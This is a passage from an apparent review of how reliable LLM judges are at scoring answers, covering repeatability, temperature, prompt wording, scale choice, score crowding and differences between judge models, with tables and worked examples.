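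On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier tested only pairwise verdicts. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for the DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen3, all well below the usual standard of 0.8. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the pairs. Yagubyan's 13.6% implies a similar figure, since three runs would all agree about 65% of the time if every verdict had an 86.4% chance of matching the majority.

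The reasoning models scored more consistently than Llama, but they also differ from it in age and training, so the study doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. *ListQA* (2026), a newer benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, used OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B as its judge. The judge graded 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score in all five runs, and the models' average scores barely changed. Checking facts on a list requires much less subjective judgement than grading helpfulness from 1 to 10, so this is probably close to the best case for consistency.

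A more capable model isn't always a more consistent judge. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had GPT-3.5 and four open 7-billion-parameter models score the same items five times at temperature 1. GPT-3.5 had by far the highest MT-Bench score of the five as a chat model, but Mistral 7B was the more consistent judge. All five models are now several generations old, but the result still shows why a judge's repeatability needs to be tested separately from its ability as a chat model.

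Repeated scores were more consistent at lower temperatures in every study that varied the temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Ranking the answers by mean score matched the intended order about equally well at all three temperatures, but the answers came from three widely separated levels, so moderate noise could hardly reorder them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that using a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but left the severity of the scores almost unchanged.

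There is only weak evidence for some researchers' worry that removing the randomness makes judges less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges on a yes/no task of spotting factual errors, and all three were less accurate without sampling. But the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and none exceeded the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

### A repeatable score can still be wrong

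Temperature 0 makes a judge repeat its most likely score, but that score may be a bad one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, which is high for a scale with 101 possible scores.

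The two judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but further from the human scores. Llama overrated the answers by 23 points on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. On mathematics, Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.03, so its scores there carried almost no information about quality. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' low correlations.

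The study is an extreme case because all the answers came from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and were often just a few words long, unlike those of a current chat model. Tiwari also doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low one could account for most of the repeatability. But the distinction holds for larger judges too. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that nine of its twelve judges were dependable with a single scoring, yet their errors ran in a direction specific to each judge, so repeating the scoring would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

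### Changing the wording

Yagubyan also ran a small test of rewording, again with comparisons only. The two judges each compared ten pairs 20 times under each of two prompts. One prompt began by calling the judge "an impartial judge". The other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added an instruction to think step by step, so it was more than a paraphrase. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of those changes may be chance, since an almost even split can produce a different majority when the same prompt is run another 20 times.

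To separate the effect of wording from general imprecision, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a statistical method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question together. Choi and colleagues put the answer in the student's place and each wording of the judge's prompt in the place of an exam question. Every answer has one hidden quality, which all wordings share, while each wording has its own thresholds for the scores and its own sharpness:

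P(score is at least k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−sharpness × (quality − threshold for k)))

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1. Under the original prompt, the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5 and the sharpness is 2, so the chance of a 4 or higher is 73%. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50% because the judge has become stricter. If the typo instead cuts the sharpness to 0.5, the chance falls to 56% because the judge now separates good answers from bad ones less cleanly.

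The researchers gave seven judges the original prompt and three lightly edited versions, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms, all at temperature 0. They calculated two numbers from the results. The first, C_V, measures sensitivity to wording. For each wording, they grouped the answers by score and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of that figure across the wordings divided by its mean, and they accept values up to 0.1. The second, ρ, measures precision as the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they accept values of at least 0.7.

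| What the judge scored | Judge | C_V | ρ | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of summaries | GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.92 | Acceptable |
| Fluency of summaries | GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.89 | Sensitive to wording |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.55 | Imprecise |
| Helpfulness of chat answers | Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.66 | Both problems |

No judge passed on every criterion. Larger models were mostly less sensitive to wording when judging text, but not when judging images. On images, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although ρ was never below 0.80. More detailed instructions often helped. GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with fuller definitions, and to 0.01 when it also had to give its reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, however, adding the reasoning step to the fuller definitions raised C_V on all five dialogue criteria.

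C_V can't detect a uniform shift in scores. If a typo made the judge lower every score by exactly one point, the same answers would still share the same scores, so the groups and C_V would not change. A low value therefore doesn't show that the scores stayed the same. Choi and colleagues also tested only tiny edits. They regard a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, so their results provide little evidence about how two teams' independently written prompts would compare.

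### Three misleading reliability statistics

Repeating or rewording prompts takes extra judge calls, so statistics that need only one run and no correct answers are tempting. Many come from classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a true score plus error. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that three of these statistics can seem to measure the judge when they actually measure the answers being graded.

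Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts, marking each fact as present or absent. Because the answers were built from known facts, Zhu knew the correct marks and could calculate every statistic from both the judge's marks and the correct ones. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the marks in the 180 answers with usable output. In the last three rows below, an answer passes if it contains at least five of the ten facts.

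| Statistic | Judge's marks | Perfect marks |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, measures whether the items on a test tend to go together:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the totals)

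KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ as well as on the judge's errors, so it is a mistake to read it as the judge's reliability. The formula is KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/σ²), where K is the number of items, p is the share of answers credited with a given item, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose each answer contains each of ten facts with an independent chance of one half. The sum of p(1 − p) is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, the variance of the totals is also 2.5, and KR-20 is zero even if the judge never makes a mistake. In Zhu's simulations, which used the judge's measured error rate, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

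The second mistake is to read the dependability index as the chance of a correct pass/fail decision. Both run from 0 to 1 and depend on the pass mark, but the index is a ratio of squared distances from that mark, and perfect marking scores only 0.543. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten facts as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how likely an answer's result is to match the one it would deserve on the whole pool. That may be useful to an exam board, but it doesn't show whether a judge marked these ten facts correctly, because it counts the choice of facts as error even when every mark is right.

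Zhu makes a related objection to Choi and colleagues, who take a ρ below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't fit to judge. Like Yagubyan's ICC, ρ depends on how much the scored answers differ. Choi and colleagues' results give the objection some support. All seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 when scoring whether a dialogue reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had few differences to detect.

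In an early pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in two runs. That would produce a perfect reliability of 1 however poor the scores were, so rerunning a judge can't show whether its scores are good. Zhu suggests instead checking the judge against correct labels or having it score the same answers under several wordings of the prompt. In simulations, varying the wording revealed its effect even for a judge that always gave the same scores under a fixed prompt. Three wordings were too few to estimate that judge's dependability precisely, though. The estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99 in 90% of the simulated studies.

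## Does the choice of scale change the scores?

MT-Bench uses a scale of 1 to 10, other tests use 0–5 or 0–100, and researchers often convert one scale into another by simple proportion. This assumes a judge that scores an answer 4 out of 5 would also score it 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100. The assumption roughly holds for tasks with clear criteria but is less safe for open-ended chat answers, although random variation between runs makes the effect of the scale hard to isolate.

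### Three scales, six judges and twelve people

Li and colleagues had six language models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, and the items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. For each item, the researchers averaged the models' scores and the students' scores separately, then used the absolute-agreement ICC to measure how closely the two averages matched.

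| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement on the pooled items was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. The 0–10 scale also had the lowest agreement on five of the six benchmarks, but it had the highest on MT-Bench.

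The MT-Bench result is weak evidence for either scale because it rests on only 25 items. With so few items, an ICC of about 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.75. Using the same items on every scale makes the comparison more precise than that, but a gap of 0.05 could easily disappear with a different 25. The pooled gap is about as small, though it rests on more items and most of the benchmarks show a gap in the same direction. Even so, changing only the temperature made Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with people on the 0–10 scale vary between 0.694 and 0.753.

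The study also doesn't compare coarse scales with fine ones, because raters could use fractions on all three. The 0–5 prompt for MT-Bench allowed one decimal place, which makes 51 possible scores. It also named five bands from "Poor" to "Excellent". A judge limited to whole numbers has six possible scores on 0–5 and eleven on 0–10, and the results don't show which would work better.

### How pooling hides weak benchmarks

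The pooled figure of 0.853 is far above the figures for summaries, truthfulness and MT-Bench because the ICC rises when items differ more. Suppose that the answers in each of two benchmarks have a variance of 0.25 in quality and that the raters' noise also has a variance of 0.25. The ICC is then 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 in each benchmark. If the answers in one average 1 out of 5 and those in the other average 4, pooling them adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance between answers:

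ICC = 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 0.25) = 0.91

The raters only have to give low scores to most items in one benchmark and high scores to most in the other. They are no better at telling apart two answers from the same benchmark.

The same property makes the MT-Bench figure look worse than it is. On the 0–5 scale, the judges' average score differed from the people's average by 8.5% of the scale, the smallest gap on any of the six benchmarks. Yet the ICC was the lowest of the six, which suggests that the MT-Bench answers differed little in quality. The judges did fairly well at estimating roughly how good an answer was, but not at separating similar answers.

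The judges also agreed less with one another than people did. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.632 for the six judges and 0.899 for the twelve people. These figures appear to describe the reliability of each group's average, which rises with the number of raters. By the standard formula, six people would reach about 0.82, so panel size explains part of the gap but not most of it.

Li and colleagues then compared each judge with itself across the three scales, using all the items in each benchmark and converting the scores to a common range. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had an ICC of 0.868 and Mistral 7B had one of 0.479.

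The ICC of 0.740 reflects ordinary run-to-run variation as well as any effect of the scale, because the judges ran at temperature 1. They didn't score the items twice on the same scale, so the two can't be separated. Yagubyan's two judges had ICCs of 0.575 and 0.774 when they repeated scores on a single scale. Those were different judges and a narrower set of answers, but an ICC of 0.740 is evidently possible without any change of scale.

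### Thirteen ranges with everything else fixed

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested a wider variety of scales, including some that nobody would normally choose. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, wrote 2,284 answers to questions from six benchmarks and then graded them on thirteen ranges. The prompt named the lowest and highest scores, asked for one number and was otherwise the same each time. The researchers converted each result to a 0–100 scale:

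converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The reference range was 0–5. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of converted scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. The table shows seven of the twelve, with shares calculated from the published counts. Its last column gives the average on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The average for 0–5 was 97.4.

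| Range | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points | Arena-Hard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 93.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 94.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% | 89.9 |

Of the ranges compared with 0–5, 0–10 gave the scores closest to it, so the 14.2% figure overstates the effect of choosing between ordinary scales. On 0–10, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 4.8% on MATH-500, a set of school-level and competition mathematics problems, to 20.0% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints.

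Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks to compare checkable tasks with tasks that call for more judgement. On the four checkable benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and programming, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On the four that call for more judgement, the average was 19.9%. Arena-Hard, in the second group, is an exception, since its 9.9% was lower than the figure for three of the four checkable benchmarks. Nearly all its answers scored close to full marks, which left little room for movement. IFEval, also in the second group, had the highest figure, 26.0%, although its explicit constraints are easier to check than the quality of an essay. Leaving it out lowers the group's average to 17.9%, so the difference between the groups doesn't depend on it.

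The experiment has no second run on 0–5, so we don't know how often the scores would have changed without a change of scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5-mini at temperature 0 both times. It gave exactly the same score in 64.4% of cases on the ten-point MT-Bench scale and 79.6% on five-point scales for summaries. One point on 0–5 is worth 20 points after conversion, so even a one-point change in a repeated run would count as a movement of more than 10. Ordinary variation could therefore account for much of the 9.6% on the 0–10 scale. It does not explain the lower averages well, because random changes should raise the average about as often as they lower it.

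### How much could rounding explain?

Suppose the judge gives every answer a fixed underlying score between 0 and 100, then converts it to the scale in use and rounds to the nearest whole number. When converted back to 0–100, the possible scores are 20 points apart on a 0–5 scale and 10 points apart on a 0–10 scale. An underlying score of 92 becomes 5 out of 5, which converts back to 100, or 9 out of 10, which converts back to 90.

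If the judge's assessments are spread evenly, the two converted scores differ for half the answers, always by exactly 10 points. Kim and colleagues counted only larger differences, so this kind of rounding can't explain any of the 9.6%. Those scores changed because the judge's assessment changed, either because of the new scale or by chance.

However, rounding can explain the lower averages. If 41% of the Arena-Hard answers went from 5 out of 5 to 9 out of 10, the average would fall by 4.1 points, which matches the observed drop, and none of those answers would cross the 10-point threshold. On MATH-500 the average hardly changed, which fits with the judge giving correct solutions full marks on either scale. The prompt did not require whole numbers, so the judge could have given 4.6 on the 0–5 scale, but it gave 5 in 78.9% of cases.

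Rounding can change scores more on a narrow scale. With one decimal place, 0.3–0.7 has only five possible scores, 25 points apart after conversion. If the unrounded scores were spread evenly, rounding would move about 20% of them by more than 10 points, close to the observed 19.4%. The match is partly coincidence, because the real scores were bunched at the top, where rounding to either scale usually gives full marks.

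GPT-5-mini also graded eight chat models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard with six of the ranges. All six gave the same ranking on each benchmark, even though the 0.74–1.48 range lowered the Arena-Hard averages by 9.8 points. The models were far apart in quality, with averages from 42.3 to 96.4 out of 100 when graded on the 0–5 range. The closest pair on Arena-Hard was 2 points apart, which is about 0.2 on a 1–10 scale. In the 2023 MT-Bench table, five models fell within a tenth of that gap. The result supports comparing well-separated models on any sensible scale, provided that they are all graded on the same one.

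*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found something similar for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The researchers tried three grading prompts, one of them with a 0–7 scale, and averaged 64 scores per solution. The rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9. Rankings based on one score per solution would agree less well.

### Ranges with an awkward maximum

The largest failures occurred when Kim and colleagues set the top of the range at an awkward number. On 6.0–7.0, an average of 16.0% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the result on 0–100, the reference for this test, compared with 81.5% on 6.2–7.2. The two ranges are equally wide, but on 6.2–7.2 the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, and 7.0 converts to only 80. It apparently treated 7 as the top mark although the prompt set the maximum at 7.2.

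A preference for round numbers doesn't explain every case. On a scale of 3.7–4.7, the judge's most common score was 4.6, which is no rounder than 4.7. On a scale of 3.33–4.07, it most often gave the maximum, 4.07, and only 12.4% of scores moved by more than 10 points. Scores also changed little on a scale of 1.3–2.04, partly because 2, the round number just below the maximum, still converts to about 95.

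The researchers made scores more consistent across scales by telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On MATH-500, 64.8% of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale had differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and the instruction cut this share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A judge can recognise a fully correct solution to a mathematics problem more easily than a perfect answer to an open-ended request, so the instruction is less useful for chat.

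These ranges are artificial, but they show that some of a judge's scores come from habits about numbers rather than from working out the quality first and then placing it on the scale. Judges differed greatly in how sensitive they were to the choice of range. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges, 5.3% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of scores from Llama 3.1 8B.

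### Why scores crowd together

A judge that uses only part of a ten-point scale can make fewer distinctions than the scale allows. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across most of the 1–10 scale, while Qwen3-235B gave scores near 10 to most of the same solutions, so the quality of the solutions can't explain the difference.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) describes what a judge loses by using a narrow band. If a judge squeezes qualities from 1 to 10 evenly into a smaller band of scores, the difference in quality that guarantees different scores is

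difference needed = step between scores × 9 ÷ (highest score used − lowest score used)

If a judge gives only whole numbers from 7 to 10, two answers must differ in quality by 1 × 9 ÷ 3 = 3 points to be sure of getting different scores. Answers with qualities of 4 and 6 may therefore get the same score, even if the judge can detect that one is better.

Scores crowd near the top partly because current chat models give many good answers. Not defining what each score means probably adds to the crowding, because a judge that finds no clear fault has little reason to choose one high score over another. Always taking the judge's most likely score also hides small differences in its probabilities, which can be recovered by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

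Judges also favour particular numbers regardless of the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five small open models for a random number from the scoring range. A model without favourites would give each number the same probability. The researchers then used the departures from equal probability to correct the models' scores:

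corrected probability ∝ original probability × (equal share ÷ probability in the random-number test)^λ

The exponent λ sets the strength of the correction. On a scale with five scores, the equal share is 20%, so if a model picks 4 as its random number 40% of the time, a full correction (λ = 1) halves the weight of a 4. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

When the random-number prompt also described the grading task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores for summaries from 0.344 to 0.380 and cut the squared error from 2.15 to 1.02. For the helpfulness of chat answers, the correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, and the error barely changed. A bias toward certain numbers therefore accounts for at most a small part of the problems with these judges' chat scores.

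Reversing the scale is another way to test whether judges use numbers as plain labels. Kim and colleagues made 1 the best mark on MT-Bench, so a judge that followed the instructions should have changed an 8 to a 3 (11 minus the original score). GPT-5.4 gave matching scores for 58.9% of the answers, compared with 74.4% when it repeated the normal scale. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 62.3% and 95.6%. All seven judges matched their original scores less often after the reversal than in a plain repeat, by 7 to 33 percentage points. Because the plain repeats measured ordinary variation, these gaps are good evidence that the direction of the numbers affects the scores.

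Scores can also crowd toward the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale, and looks for the same tendency in clinical scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports a similar pattern for essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Even perfect judges would show some of this pattern, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated, and those with the lowest include some that people underrated. This can't fully explain the much larger gap at the top, which also reflects the general severity of most of these judges.

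### Describing each score

Describing what each score means may make a scale less vague, but the order of the descriptions can affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges a written description for each score from 1 to 5. They then reversed or shuffled the list, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows how many of 320 MT-Bench answers received a different score than they did with the original list.

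| Change to the list | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 down to 1 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Descriptions in random order | 28.4% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Letters A to E | 19.7% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| Roman numerals | 23.1% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

Most of GPT-4o's changes were by one point. The judges ran at temperature 0, but the researchers didn't measure how many scores would change if the same list were used twice. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the effect of the list.

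The new scores were not consistently worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 for the ordinary list, 0.584 for the reversed list and 0.595 for random order. The score each judge gave most often also stayed the same under most of the changes. With the ordinary list, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and GPT-4o most often gave a 4. Adding a reference answer labelled with a score of 1 to 4 had a stronger effect, moving several judges' scores towards that number.

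Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the effect of a score description's position from that of its meaning by having models grade each answer with the descriptions in ten different orders. Every score appeared equally often in each place, so a judge unaffected by position would choose each of the five places 20% of the time. On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 26.2% of the time and the first 18.9%. GPT-OSS-20B instead chose the first place more often (23.2%) than the last (17.5%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Position bias is usually a problem of pairwise comparison, but the order of the listed scores can also cause it in single-answer grading.

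The effect seems larger when choosing the best of several answers. With four answers per question, the usual order and the average of the ten orders gave different top answers for 15–29% of MT-Bench questions, depending on the judge. Ties probably inflate this figure. At temperature 0, repeating one order gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several answers may share first place, while an average over ten orders can separate them.

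Xu and colleagues also varied the number of described scores. For five of the six judges, position bias was weakest with three or five scores and strongest with two or nine. Gemma 3 27B's bias, on a measure from 0 to 1, was 0.114 with five scores and 0.220 with nine. However, the nine-score test covered only stories and summaries, while the tests with fewer scores also covered two sets of chat answers. Even with five scores, Gemma's bias was stronger on the stories and summaries than on the chat answers. The difference in texts may therefore explain some of the stronger bias with nine scores.

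## Do different judge models give the same scores?

Li and colleagues' six judges agreed with one another less on MT-Bench answers than twelve people did. Their ICC shows how large the disagreement was but not what kind it was. One judge may be stricter than another by a constant amount, spread its scores over a narrower part of the scale, or put the answers in a different order. A linear correction can fix some of these differences:

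corrected score = a + b × score

The invented scores below show which ones. The last two rows give the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) that remains after the best correction.

| Answer | Reference judge | Stricter by 1 | Half the spread | Different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
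| E | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Correlation with the reference | | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Error after adding a constant | | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Error after a linear correction | | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Adding 1 to every score corrects the stricter judge's scores. For the judge with half the spread, b = 2 stretches the scores and a = −10 brings them back to the right level. The best line hardly helps for the judge that ranks the answers in a different order, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which score is higher.

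*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates severity with a many-facet Rasch model, a form of item response theory. It places the quality of each text and the severity of each rater on one shared scale. For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1,

log(P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)) = quality − rater's severity − criterion's severity − threshold for c

The criterion's severity allows for high marks being harder to get for coherence, say, than for fluency. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.5 for a lenient judge. If the text gets one of these two scores, it has a 62% chance of getting the higher one. For a judge whose severity is 1 higher, the chance falls to 38%. The model has only one severity for each judge, so it counts differences in how judges spread or order their scores as unexplained error.

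### Five judges on the same MT-Bench answers

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer every MT-Bench question ten times. The same five models then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. Each column below gives one judge's average scores.

| Model that answered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
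| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

All three kinds of disagreement appear here. Gemini and Claude differ almost entirely in severity, since subtracting 1.2 from Gemini's averages reproduces Claude's to within about 0.12 points. Llama's averages cover only 0.67 points, compared with 2.72 for Gemini's, but the two sets correlate at 0.93, so a linear correction would bring them fairly close. Qwen's averages cover just 0.15 points, no more than the margin of error on each of them, so stretching them would mostly magnify noise. Qwen's scores also place Qwen in a tie for first, while the other four judges all rank it last.

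Zhu and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score when a single judge grades the answers. Rankings are less affected, because a judge's severity largely cancels out when the same judge grades every model. Even so, a judge chosen at random picked a different best model from the five-judge average in roughly half of the simulated benchmark runs, and grading more answers didn't help. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart on that average, so they were hard to separate. All five judges rated Gemini's answers above Llama's.

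A judge's severity also depends on the task. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, Gemini went from the most lenient of the five judges to one of the harshest. The wording of the prompt can matter too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rephrasing the Portuguese scoring guide left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau 0.89), but rephrasing the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). A correction for severity measured on one benchmark or prompt may therefore fail on another.

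### What happens when a new version replaces the judge

Zheng and colleagues' warning about changing the judge proved justified. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports MT-Bench scores for one model's answers from both GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. The average was 3.36 with GPT-4 and 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo. The drop was somewhat larger on the opening questions (1.03 points) than on the follow-ups (0.76).

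*LLM Judges as Raters* reports a broader test, in which twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would have missed these differences. On a separate set of English essays, the standard deviation of the judges' average scores was 8 to 15 times that of two trained people's averages.

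The study also compared five older judges with their successors on the Brazilian essays.

| Old judge → new judge | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

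New versions were not consistently stricter or more accurate. The largest shift, 133 points, corresponds to about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 partway through a project could mistake this shift for a sharp decline in essay quality. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays.

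Correcting for the judges' severity removed only part of their error. Adjusting each judge's average to match the human scores on 100 essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, and a linear correction cut it to 154. The remaining error reflects disagreement about individual essays, some of it due to unreliability in the human scores.

### Copying scores from one paper to another

Comparing scores from papers that use different judges can reverse the ranking of two models, even when the difference between them is clear. Suppose one paper reports a score of 8.20 for Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and another reports 8.58 for Llama 3.3 70B with Gemini as the judge. A table combining these scores would rank Llama higher, although all five of Zhu and colleagues' judges preferred Gemini's answers on average.

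Gemini's averages are 1.04 to 1.71 points higher than GPT-5.2's, depending on which model wrote the answers, so a fixed conversion between the judges wouldn't make their scores comparable. Grading the original answers again with one judge is safer, but it is possible only if the earlier researchers published the answers as well as the averages.

The old judge may also no longer be available to grade new models. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the essay study when its provider restricted access. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* also points out that a company can change a model without telling users, so a paper that names only "GPT-4" may not identify the judge precisely enough.

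Changing the judge matters much less when the task leaves little room for judgement. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks after GPT-5.4 had graded them. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 percentage points. Some of these tasks are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where a judge mostly has to recognise the chosen option.

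### Are larger and newer judges better?

A shift in scores might be worth accepting if the new judge were more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this using four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, as judges. Two outside models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, were additional references. The table shows how often judges matched the datasets' labels.

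| Dataset | Judge's task | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Compare two answers, often with a misleading one | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | Compare two answers | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Compare two answers | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | Grade one answer on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

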